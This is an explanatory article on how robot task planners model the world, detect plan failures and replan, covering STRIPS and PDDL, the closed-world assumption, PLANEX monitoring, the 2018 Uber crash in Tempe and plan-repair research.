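# Robot replanning in open worlds, and why it matters for safety that planners can be updated

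## How a robot plans, and what its world model leaves out

A planning robot works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal before it acts, instead of following a fixed routine. The program that chooses the sequence, the task planner, relies on a description of the world that engineers wrote in advance. It covers which objects there are, what is true of them, and what each action changes. In a factory, engineers can arrange the surroundings to fit the description. In a hospital or an apartment block they mostly cannot, because people shut doors, move furniture and change their minds. Designers therefore have to decide what the robot should do when something happens that they did not foresee, and who should be able to correct it. One answer is an updatable planner, whose facts, goals, constraints and action rules people can change while the robot is in use, without reprogramming it. Letting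 people correct a robot may well make it safer, but people also make bad corrections, and an engineer's safety check may no longer hold after the rules change.

Robots are spreading quickly beyond the factory. Shipments of professional service robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), while some 5 million industrial robots already work in factories. Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of the shipments, followed by hospitality robots and then cleaning robots, according to federation figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Buyers also took about 7,000 full-size humanoids, whose current uses often require a remote human operator. Even a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if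 it makes 10,000 movements a day, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady's *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026).

### States, actions and plans

The vocabulary of task planning goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971 and ran on Shakey, an early mobile robot. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the robot can act, and *effects*, the facts that the action makes true or false. A *goal* is a set of facts that the robot must make true, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds. The preconditions and effects of all the actions form the action model. The action model and the current state together make up the world model.

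In the simplest version, a state *s* is just a set of true facts, and each action *a* comes with three more sets: pre(*a*), its preconditions; add(*a*), the facts it makes true; and del(*a*), the facts it makes false. The robot can perform *a* in *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action removes the facts it makes false from the state, then adds the facts it makes true. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains every goal fact. Validity therefore depends only on the model, not on the actual building.

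Take a search robot at one end of a corridor, a simplified version of the search-and-rescue scenario that Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, in *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, ran on a real machine. The robot can drive along the corridor, go in and out of rooms through open doors, and search the room it is in. Its designers gave it no action for closed doors. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard language for planning problems, the action of entering a room might look like this:

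```
(:action enter-room
   :parameters   (?h - spot ?r - room ?d - door)
   :precondition (and (robot-at ?h) (connects ?d ?h ?r) (open ?d))
   :effect       (and (robot-at ?r) (not (robot-at ?h))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, which the planner fills with particular objects. The robot must be at corridor spot ?h, door ?d must join that spot to room ?r, and the door must be open. Afterwards the robot is in the room and no longer in the corridor.

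PDDL began as the notation for a 1998 planning competition. In *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) aimed to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, and deliberately left out advice about which actions to use. This matters for safety because the rule above lets the robot enter any room with an open door, even a dangerous one. If the designers want the robot to stay out of a room with a gas leak, they have to write that in, for instance as another precondition.

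The initial state has three corridor spots in a row, hall-start, outside-room1 and hall-end. It has one room, room1, and an open door, door1, between that room and the middle spot. The robot is at hall-start. The goal is that the robot has searched room1 and is at hall-end. Five steps achieve it:

| Step | Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to outside-room1 | Robot at hall-start, next to outside-room1 | Robot at outside-room1 |
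| 2 | Enter room1 | Robot at outside-room1, door1 open | Robot in room1 |
| 3 | Search room1 | Robot in room1 | Room1 searched |
| 4 | Leave room1 | Robot in room1, door1 open | Robot at outside-room1 |
| 5 | Move to hall-end | Robot at outside-room1, next to hall-end | Robot at hall-end |

Step 4 needs an open door, and no earlier step opens one. The planner treats door1 as still open from the initial state because, under a rule in the manual by Ghallab and colleagues, an action leaves unchanged any fact its effects don't mention. Without such a rule, every action would need a list of everything it leaves unchanged. But the rule also means that, in the planner's model, only the robot's own actions change anything. If someone or a draught shuts door1 during step 3, the robot's action model gives it no way to leave the room.

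### What a closed world leaves out

Now suppose the corridor has a second room that is missing from the model. The robot cannot search it, because the planner builds its possible actions by filling in the variables with objects from a list. Since room2 is not on the list, no plan can contain the step "search room2". Changing the goal to "search every room" does not help, because "every room" means every listed room. The five-step plan still counts as valid, so the robot finishes without searching the second room, and its records do not show that it missed one.

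This is an example of the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the world model does not mention as false or nonexistent. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, set it out for databases, using the example of an airline. If the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. The assumption reduces how much the database has to store. In another of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students give twelve possible facts about who teaches whom, of which four are true. Without the closed-world assumption, the database would also have to store the eight false ones to answer the question "who does not teach student B?" In larger domains, the false facts usually outnumber the true ones by far more.

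Reiter acknowledged that storing only the positive facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", but thought this assumption was warranted in most applications. It is clearly warranted for an airline, which decides which flights exist, but nobody has that kind of control over a corridor in a damaged building or over a nursing home.

The assumption that unrecorded facts are false affects more than missing rooms. If nobody has recorded whether door1 is open, the planner treats it as closed, and the state looks the same as if someone had checked and found it closed. A sensor reading can fix that. But the model also has no action with "open" among its effects, so no plan can open a door, even if the robot has an arm that could push one. Further sensing won't add the missing action, so somebody has to, perhaps a user who tells the robot that it can push doors.

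In the original version of the corridor, Talamadupula and colleagues gave their planner an even sparser model, with only the two ends and the path between them, so at first the only sensible plan was to drive to the far end. The planner relied on the closed-world assumption, as they note most state-of-the-art planners did, and they had to add a way to state goals about people and rooms the robot had yet to find.

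Designers keep the assumption mainly because planning with unknowns takes much more computation. If a building has 20 doors and each may be open or closed, there are 2²⁰ possible initial states, a little over a million, and a plan that works in all of them is much harder to find than a plan for one. Even when the initial state is fully known, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in basic STRIPS, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method is fast in every case. Some planners can handle partly known states, but designers still have a reason to keep models small, so they leave many things out on purpose.

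### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

Even if the designers listed every room and door correctly, the plan could still fail, because nobody can list all the conditions on which an action's success depends. This is called the qualification problem. *Circumscription*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy, illustrates it with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another.

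The enter-room action has three preconditions, but it could easily have ten. For example, the doorway must be wide enough, the floor must bear the robot's weight, the threshold must be clear of rubble, no injured person can be lying behind the door, and the battery must last. Adding these preconditions makes the model better, and it is clearly worth adding the ones that are dangerous to violate. But the robot then has more to check at each doorway, and the list is still incomplete.

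McCarthy's other example is the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle can be solved neatly by describing each state with three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so that the task is to get from 331 to 000. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a "dunce", who proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. The dunce then suggests a helicopter. When the exasperated questioner reveals the official solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

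This is annoying, but it contains no error of logic. The text of the puzzle does not entail that there is no bridge, so the three-number description rests on something other than deduction. McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to the conclusion that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. In ordinary logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion, but a new fact such as "the boat has a leak" can overturn one that rests on circumscription.

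Puzzle solvers can rely on circumscription because, by convention, the text mentions everything that matters. A real river crossing has no such convention, and McCarthy wrote that circumscription is then only "a rule of conjecture". A robot's plan is likewise a conjecture that nothing outside the model will interfere, however rigorously the planner derived the steps.

Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested using probabilities instead, and ignoring the bridge because it is unlikely. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading of the situation before they even think of bridges and sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This goes too far as an argument against probabilistic planning in general. Planners have handled uncertain effects for decades, and it is useful for a robot to allow, say, a 5% chance that a door sticks. But a designer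 must think of sticking doors to include that 5%, so probabilities don't solve the qualification problem, which concerns possibilities missing from the model.

In the survey *Execution Monitoring*, Fritz (2005) argues that planning with any algorithm involves assumptions about the world that can be wrong, so a robot should keep checking whether its plan still holds and be able to replan when it does not. This applies to updatable planners too. A rule that a user adds, such as "you can push doors", also has unlisted conditions, such as that nobody is standing on the other side.

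### From plan to movement

Most planning robots divide the work into layers that run at very different speeds. At the top, a task planner may take from a fraction of a second to minutes, and it usually runs only at the start and when something relevant has changed. Below it, a motion planner turns a step such as "move to outside-room1" into a path around obstacles, typically within tens of milliseconds to a few seconds. At the bottom, a controller sends commands to the motors and corrects small errors, often between a hundred and a thousand times a second. These figures are rough and differ a good deal between robots.

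This division determines which surprises each layer can handle. When someone steps out of a doorway right in front of the robot, the task planner is too slow to help, so the controller or a separate emergency stop has to act. If the person then stands still, the motion planner can find a way around. The task planner is needed only if the corridor is impassable. But the fast layers cannot make up for a gap in the world model. A motion planner will steer the robot past the open door of an unlisted room because it treats the doorway as free space.

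In the robot that Talamadupula and colleagues used, the planner sent its plans as scripts to a separate program, the goal manager, which broke them into simple actions for the motor control system. Before the planner was added, the goal manager could pursue only the goals covered by its stock of human-written scripts. Sensor reports travelled the other way, up to the planner. The robot did not have the resources to watch for everything, so the planner had to specify which kinds of thing, such as doorways, were worth reporting.

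Many newer robots depart from this design or replace parts of it. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In a robot, it can turn a spoken request into a goal, suggest the steps of a plan or draft the PDDL. Rachman and colleagues write that general-purpose models now show an "astonishing ability" to run robots.

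A learned policy is a trained network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Its performance varies widely from task to task. It has no explicit action model, so a user cannot read or edit a rule about doors, for example. Its training data also leave things out, and these gaps are much harder to identify than those in an explicit model.

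## What counts as an unexpected event, and how a robot notices one

Whether an event is unexpected depends on the robot's world model, not on how unusual the event is. A door closing at six every evening is unexpected for a robot whose model represents the door as open all day. The US defence research agency DARPA used a definition of this kind in SAIL-ON, its programme on machines that cope with novelty. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme counts a situation as novel if it violates "implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world".

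*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty as a change in the environment itself. This lets testers compare two robots on the same change even if the robots have had different experiences. Once a robot is at work, though, identifying the errors in its own model is more useful, because someone has to fix them.

### Five ways to contradict a world model

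An event can contradict a recorded fact, the set of objects, the effects of an action, an assumption about people, or the goal. The search robot in the corridor could meet all five:

| What the event contradicts | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A draught shuts door1, which the model records as open | The recorded fact |
| The set of objects | The robot passes room2, which is not on its list | The list of objects |
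| An action's effects | The robot tries to enter room1, but its wheels slip on a raised threshold and it stays outside | The action model |
| The behaviour of people | A rescue worker shuts every door after checking the room behind it | The assumption that only the robot changes anything |
| The goal | The rescue leader calls the robot back before it has finished | The goal |

Some of these are much easier to fix than others. A sensor reading can overwrite a wrong fact immediately. With the threshold, someone has to realise that the next attempt will fail too, and add a precondition. The rescue worker is a subtler problem because she will also shut the next door, so a robot that only corrects facts, such as whether door1 is open, will keep being surprised. When the goal changes, the robot's model of the corridor may still be entirely correct.

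The categories overlap. A shut door is just a wrong fact if a draught shut it, but it suggests a gap in the model of people if the worker did, and the robot sees the same door either way. A similar difficulty arises with SAIL-ON's eight-level hierarchy in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), which puts each novelty in the level that fits best. The hierarchy sorts events by what is new in the world, such as objects, agents or relations, and its "goals" level refers to the goals of other agents. This is useful for designing tests, but less useful for deciding which part of a planner to correct.

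### Noise, faults and uncertainty in the model

Sensor noise can look like an unexpected event. If glare makes an open door look closed to a camera, the world still matches the robot's model and only the reading is wrong. A second look from another angle will often reveal the error. A hardware fault is harder to tell apart from an unexpected event. If a wheel motor dies, "move" stops having its usual effect, just as it would on ice. Faults need separate treatment because the robot has to be repaired, and a better description of the corridor won't help.

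An outcome that the model already allows for does not count as unexpected either. A contingent plan contains branches for different outcomes, for example to look at door1, enter if it is open, and otherwise drive on. For a robot with this plan, a closed door is an ordinary outcome, as is a sticking door for a probabilistic planner that allows for one. But a plan cannot have a branch for every outcome. Lascarides, in the lecture *Planning and acting in the real world*, says that realistic environments have "unbounded indeterminacy", which is why a robot needs execution monitoring, or checking during execution that things are going according to plan.

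A harder case is an event that the designers knew about but judged too rare to model. Suppose they guessed that a door would blow shut once in 10,000 runs, and left this out to keep the model small. It should still count as unexpected, because the robot's plans and checks depend only on the model. But the designers can't claim that it was unforeseeable, and they could have prepared a fallback, such as stopping and calling for help, without modelling draughts. Whether an event is rare also depends on how often the robots run, since a fleet that makes 50,000 runs should expect a door to blow shut about five times.

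### Checking whether the rest of the plan can still work

A robot that compared the whole state with the predicted state after every step of its plan would raise alarms constantly. As Fikes and Nilsson (1993) noted in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, the two states rarely match exactly, and most of the differences are irrelevant to the plan.

PLANEX, the monitor on the robot Shakey, checked only the facts that the remaining steps needed. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explained how to find them by working backwards from the goal. Let *K*(*n*+1) be the goal facts of a plan with *n* steps. The condition that must hold before step *i* is then

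*K*(*i*) = pre(*aᵢ*) ∪ (*K*(*i*+1) \ add(*aᵢ*))

Before step *i*, the step's preconditions must be true, along with any facts the robot will need afterwards that the step does not supply. No step in a valid plan deletes a fact that must be true after it, so the formula omits deletions.

The corridor plan should end with room1 searched and the robot at hall-end. Step 5, the move to hall-end, supplies the robot's final position but not the search. Before step 5, therefore, the robot must be at outside-room1 and must already have searched room1. Step 4, leaving the room, supplies the position at outside-room1. It needs the robot to be in room1 and door1 to be open, and the search must still have happened. Carrying on to the start, and leaving out the fixed layout of the corridor, gives these conditions:

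| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Finished | Room1 searched, robot at hall-end |
| Before step 5 (move to hall-end) | Room1 searched, robot at outside-room1 |
| Before step 4 (leave room1) | Room1 searched, robot in room1, door1 open |
| Before step 3 (search room1) | Robot in room1, door1 open |
| Before step 2 (enter room1) | Robot at outside-room1, door1 open |
| Before step 1 (move to outside-room1) | Robot at hall-start, door1 open |

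The condition before step 3 includes an open door, even though the robot can search a room with the door shut, because step 4 needs the door open and step 3 doesn't open it. If the door shuts just after the robot enters, the monitor can detect the problem before the search instead of at the exit. The condition before step 5 no longer includes the door, so the robot can ignore it.

PLANEX went down such a list from the top until it found a condition that held, then performed the matching step. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, called this an optimistic bias, because the monitor first checks whether the robot is closer to the goal than planned. Suppose another robot reports that it has searched room1 while our robot is still waiting outside. The condition before step 5 now holds, so our robot skips three steps and drives to hall-end. If instead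 its wheels slip on the threshold, only the condition before step 2 holds, and it tries to enter again. If door1 shuts while it is inside, none of the conditions holds and PLANEX calls for a new plan, but none exists because no action in this model opens a door.

Fikes described how a longer run should go, in which Shakey pushes three boxes together. Shakey's model put one of these boxes in the wrong place, omitted another box and recorded a closed door as open. The robot would bump into the omitted box, back away, photograph it and add it to the model. After correcting the misplaced box's position, it would skip a push because that box was already beside one of the others. When it found the door closed, it would plan a route through two other doors. In 1971, the design could already handle an object missing from the model, but only because the driving routine included a response to bumping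 into things.

Fikes stated that if the check passes, the remaining steps will complete the task, provided the actions have the effects in their descriptions. Fritz pointed out that if they don't, PLANEX can repeat a step forever. The raised threshold would cause this, since the condition before step 2 is still true after every failed attempt. A limit on attempts would end the loop but wouldn't reveal why the step was failing. According to Fikes and Nilsson, PLANEX also made no allowance for sensor error, and it did not gather more data when it could not determine whether a fact was true.

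### When a plan still works but is no longer the best

A plan can remain valid while a better one becomes available. In robot football, where a robot typically observes the game ten times a second, replanning after every observation takes too long, but ignoring the changes can leave the robot with a poor plan. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, proposed a quicker way to check whether the current plan is still optimal.

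A planner searching for the lowest-cost plan rejects many alternatives along the way. For each step of the chosen plan, their method stores these alternatives, the conditions under which each is possible, and a formula for its cost. When something changes, the monitor recalculates only the conditions and formulas that involve the changed facts. If an alternative now looks better than the current plan, the monitor triggers replanning.

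Their example is a shopper choosing between two markets. Suppose, with invented figures, market 1 costs 10 in driving and 3 per item, while market 2 costs 20 in driving and 2 per item. For 5 items, market 1 is cheaper, at 25 against 30. If the order grows to 15 items before the shopper leaves, market 2 is cheaper, at 50 against 55. Going to market 1 would still work, so a check like the one in PLANEX would pass, but the cost check detects that market 1 is no longer the cheaper choice.

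Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on 2,574 simulated shopping cases, changing a fact or a number in each and comparing the check with planning again from scratch. The check was 209 times faster on average, and slower in only 8 cases. It confirmed that the old plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. In the other 684 it triggered replanning because a better plan might exist, but in 340 of these, about half, the old plan was still the best. These unnecessary replans seem acceptable because Fritz and McIlraith also proved that whenever the monitor continues with a plan, that plan is still optimal according to the model.

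Designers can have the planner weigh danger as well as time or money, so that the monitor can detect when a plan that would still work has become riskier than an alternative. But the monitor can compare only the risks and alternatives in its model. If a third market opens and nobody adds it to the model, the monitor will not flag the current plan. It will also miss an unlisted doorway, which may justify a new plan even though no action has failed.

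### Silent failures

In a silent failure, every check passes because the model has no term for what went wrong. Suppose gas is leaking into room1. The robot is in the room and the door is open, so the condition before step 3 holds. Each later condition also holds, and the robot reports success. A more thorough monitor of the same kind would not help, because none of the conditions involves gas.

A robot can miss an event because its sensors don't detect it or because its planner can't represent what they detect. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult et al., 2020) distinguishes novelty in the world, in what an agent observes and in the agent's internal state. If the robot has no gas sensor, it can't observe the leak. If there is a warning sign on the door, the camera may record it, but the robot has no way to turn the image into a fact the planner can use. A person who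 smells the gas could get around both problems by telling the robot to stay out of room1, provided that the planner accepts new constraints.

Work on monitoring has often left out the step of turning sensor data into facts. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) explains that the SIPE planning system assumed new information would reach its monitor already expressed as logical statements. That is a reasonable way to divide up a research problem, but many silent failures occur in the step it leaves out.

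Broader checks can catch some of them. In *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, Fernandez and Simmons (1998) arranged an indoor robot's monitors in layers, from general to specific. The general monitors are meant to cover situations that nobody anticipated, and the specific ones to detect known problems quickly. A general monitor might check whether the robot is taking far longer than usual to cross a room. This check can work without identifying what is wrong, as can statistical tests for unfamiliar camera images. But the timer would not detect the gas leak, because the robot searches room1 at its normal speed.

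### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car developed by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so neither darkness nor a broken part explains why it failed to avoid her.

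The system sorted each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and used the class to predict where the object would go. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules. The system generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk, but it could predict a path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions.

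| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
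| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. For about four seconds, none of its predictions put her in the car's path. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. It was designed not to brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

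Those four seconds come close to a silent failure. The sensors had detected her, but the collision check kept passing because the system wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Her classification kept changing, which was a sign that something didn't fit, so the failure wasn't completely silent. She also kept moving when the system predicted she would stand still. A monitor could have compared that prediction with her movement, but the system treated her as a new object each time her classification changed, which left no history to compare.

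This is also a real example of the hard case, where people knew about an event but the model left it out. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The NTSB concluded that such crossings "should be an anticipated safety risk" in urban testing. Operators could tag the car's odd behaviour on a tablet, but this only recorded it for later.

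The gap in the model was one of several causes. The NTSB judged that the main, probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

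After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the system so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and they removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the newer software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the system would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the engineers had fixed this gap. It is much weaker evidence that the system could handle other things people do that the model leaves out, because the simulation replayed the crash the engineers had been studying.

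## Replanning and plan repair

When a robot's monitor finds that the plan is no longer valid, the robot has to make a new one during execution, which is called replanning. The planner can start from scratch, or it can edit the old plan and keep the parts that still work, which is called plan repair. The better choice depends mostly on what the new plan has to preserve.

### Three aims

A new plan may only need to reach the goal from the robot's present state, or it may also need to stay close to the old plan or keep promises that other people or robots rely on. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) describes all three aims in the same way. The robot had a plan for one initial state and goal, but the state, and perhaps the goal, has changed. Replanning means solving the new problem under constraints left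 by the old plan.

If any new plan will do, replanning adds no constraints. If the new plan should resemble the old one, each old action becomes a constraint to use that action again. If the new plan should keep promises, each promised fact becomes a constraint. The planner can violate these constraints at a penalty, because the change that prompted replanning may have made some of the old actions or promises impossible.

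A repaired plan that stays close to the old one is useful because other agents may need to hear about every change, and a supervisor may want an explanation. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, add that people may already have put a lot of effort into validating the old plan, and that a similar plan is easier on those who watch the robot. For safety, validation is probably the most important of these reasons, because a check on the old plan does not cover new actions. A small change is quicker to check but isn't necessarily safe, since a single new step can take a robot into a room full of gas.

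### How far apart two plans are

Plan stability means how little a new plan differs from the one it replaces. A common measure, which Saetti and Scala take from Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, counts the actions removed and the actions added. For an old plan *π* and a new plan *π′*, the distance is

*D*(*π*, *π′*) = |*π* \ *π′*| + |*π′* \ *π*|

The first term is the number of actions in the old plan that the new one lacks, and the second is the number of actions that are new. Repeats count separately, so doing something twice instead of once adds 1. The order of the actions makes no difference.

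Suppose the search robot's model of the corridor also includes door2, an open door between room1 and hall-end. Door1 shuts before the robot sets off, so the old five-step plan cannot work. Here are two plans that can:

| Step | Old plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to outside-room1 | Move to outside-room1 | Move to outside-room1 |
| 2 | Enter room1 by door1 | Move to hall-end | Move to hall-end |
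| 3 | Search room1 | Enter room1 by door2 | Enter room1 by door2 |
| 4 | Leave room1 by door1 | Search room1 | Search room1 |
| 5 | Move to hall-end | Leave room1 by door2 | Leave room1 by door2 |
| 6 | | | Move back to outside-room1 |
| 7 | | | Move to hall-end |
| Actions removed | | 2 | 2 |
| Actions added | | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from old plan | | 4 | 6 |

Both plans drop the two steps through door1 and add two through door2. Plan B also adds a drive back from hall-end and a second move to hall-end. Plan A is as close to the old plan as a working plan can be, because the robot can't use door1 and has to go in and out through door2.

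Suppose a medic has seen the old plan and is waiting at outside-room1. She expects the robot to come out after the search and signal whether anyone inside is injured. In plan A, the robot drives past her before the search and finishes at hall-end, so she never gets the signal. In plan B she does get it, although plan B is further from the old plan. The distance measure misses the problem with plan A because it ignores order, and the robot still visits outside-room1, only too early.

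### Treating promises as goals

William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati proposed a more direct way to protect promises in a 2005 poster paper at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. They treat each promise as an extra goal with a reward. The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward minus the total cost of its actions. If every action in the corridor costs 1 and the promise to the medic is worth *r*, plan A scores −5 and plan B scores *r* − 7, so plan B is better if *r* is more than 2. An infinite reward turns the promise into an ordinary goal that the plan must achieve.

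Their example is a traveller, Romeo, whose digital assistant has planned a walking tour of Los Angeles. Romeo has also agreed to meet his friend Bob at the California Science Center at noon. He then finds that he forgot his sneakers, and in dress shoes he is willing to walk at most 500 metres to any one place. If none of his other stops is that close to the science centre, he needs a different way to get there. A planner that tries to preserve the old tour will often cause Romeo to miss Bob.

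In another version, the hotel hosting Romeo's conference burns down. A planner that preserves the old plan still sends him to Los Angeles, which is useful only if Bob is waiting there. Cushing and Kambhampati conclude that staying close to the old plan is only a "crude heuristic for respecting commitments".

An advantage of this heuristic is that nobody has to list the promises. If the medic heard the plan over the radio and told no one that she was relying on it, the planner has no goal that protects her, but a new plan similar to the old one might still help her by accident. Unrecorded promises of this kind are probably common when a robot works among people, so it would be useful to know how often keeping the new plan close to the old one preserves these promises.

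Cushing and Kambhampati also point out that some failures change neither the state nor the goal. When Romeo's car won't start, it is still where it was and he still has to get to Los Angeles. The old plan remains valid in the model, so the planner can keep producing it. The search robot has the same problem with the raised threshold. Cushing and Kambhampati propose recording the failure as a change to the action model, so that driving Romeo's car has no effect in the model. Without a correction like this, both repair and planning from scratch will repeat the failure.

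### Repair or a fresh start

Fox and colleagues argued that stability is valuable in itself and built a repair strategy on an existing planner, LPG. In their experiments, repair changed plans less than replanning from scratch did and could also be more efficient. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, noted that these experiments covered only changes that happened before the robot started to act. They extended LPG to handle disturbances in the middle of a plan and compared it with their own repair system, SHOPFIXER. Across more than 700 problems in three benchmark domains, they too found that repair took less computation and preserved more of the plan than replanning.

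Talamadupula and colleagues tested whether one replanning aim can substitute for another. They wrote 48 problems about an automated warehouse with 1 to 12 packages to process. Packages could fall off the forklifts and transports, and these vehicles could break down and need a tow truck. For each problem, the same planner replanned with no constraints, with a penalty for every old action it dropped, or with a penalty for every promise it broke. The promises came from the old plan and included facts such as a particular package being on a particular transport.

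Each method did best on its own measure. Replanning with no constraints was faster by orders of magnitude. The method that preserved old actions produced plans most similar to the originals, but it generally broke the most promises. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the few actions it changed may have been the ones other agents relied on, and that some of the actions it kept no longer had the promised result. This is evidence against relying on similarity to protect unrecorded promises, although it comes from one simulated domain with one planner, and every promise had the same weight.

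Talamadupula and colleagues' speed result seems to contradict that of Fox and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. In the warehouse tests, the planner always searched from scratch and treated similarity to the old plan as an additional set of goals. A repair algorithm starts from the old plan, which can save much of that search. Talamadupula and colleagues considered this objection but set it aside, citing a 1995 theoretical result by Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler.

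According to Saetti and Scala, Nebel and Koehler showed that reusing a plan is PSPACE-complete, like basic STRIPS planning. Cushing and Kambhampati cite the same work for the stronger claim that making the smallest possible change to a plan is harder than planning from scratch. In the worst case, having an old plan is no help. However, we can't infer much from the worst case about a robot that finds one door shut in an otherwise familiar building, and the results from Goldman and colleagues suggest that repair often saves time.

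Until recently, repair systems made plans similar without guaranteeing that they were as similar as possible. Saetti and Scala found a way to guarantee this with an ordinary planner. They rewrite the planning problem so that the cost of a plan equals its distance from the old one:

- Using an action from the old plan costs 0, up to the number of times it occurred there.
- Using any other action, or repeating an old one more often than before, costs 1.
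- At the end, the planner must account for every old action it did not use, at a cost of 1 each.

In the corridor, plan A costs 1 for each of the two steps through door2 and 1 for each of the two abandoned steps through door1, for a total of 4, which equals its distance. Any planner that guarantees the lowest-cost plan for the rewritten problem therefore also guarantees the closest plan for the original one.

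The tests used problems from the 2018 planning competition, with the initial state disturbed by one, two or five random actions. A*, a standard search algorithm, used a simple heuristic and found the plan closest to the old one in 234 of 318 cases. It found an optimal new plan, ignoring the old one, in only 125. Delfi1, a stronger planner, found the optimal plan slightly more often than the closest one, in 243 cases against 229. The closest plan was harder to find after larger disturbances. A* found it in 85 of 106 cases after one random action, but in 72 of 106 after five.

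The guarantee doesn't hold if the planner can return a plan that isn't optimal. In the Termes domain, the method with Delfi1 gave an average distance of 0.65, compared with 29.1 for planning from scratch. With Lama, which is faster but doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, the averages were 1,160 for the method and 605 for planning from scratch.

Repair seems the better default when a disturbance is small and somebody has already checked the plan. Important promises should be goals in their own right, whether the planner repairs the plan or replans.

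### What counts as a repair

Many practical planners are hierarchical task network (HTN) planners. Engineers write methods that break a large task into smaller ones, and the planner applies these methods until only actions remain. For example, a method might break "search the floor" into "search room1" and "search room2". When something goes wrong, the planner can often redo one branch of the breakdown and leave the others alone.

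*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) found that three recent algorithms use different definitions of a valid repair. Suppose one method for a task gives the actions *a*, *b*, *c* and another gives *a′*, *b′*, *c′*. The robot does *a* and *b*, and then *c* becomes impossible. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER can restart the task with the other method, so that the robot's complete sequence is *a*, *b*, *a′*, *b′*, *c′*. The third algorithm, REWRITE, rejects this sequence because it accepts only plans that the methods could have produced from the beginning, including the actions already done.

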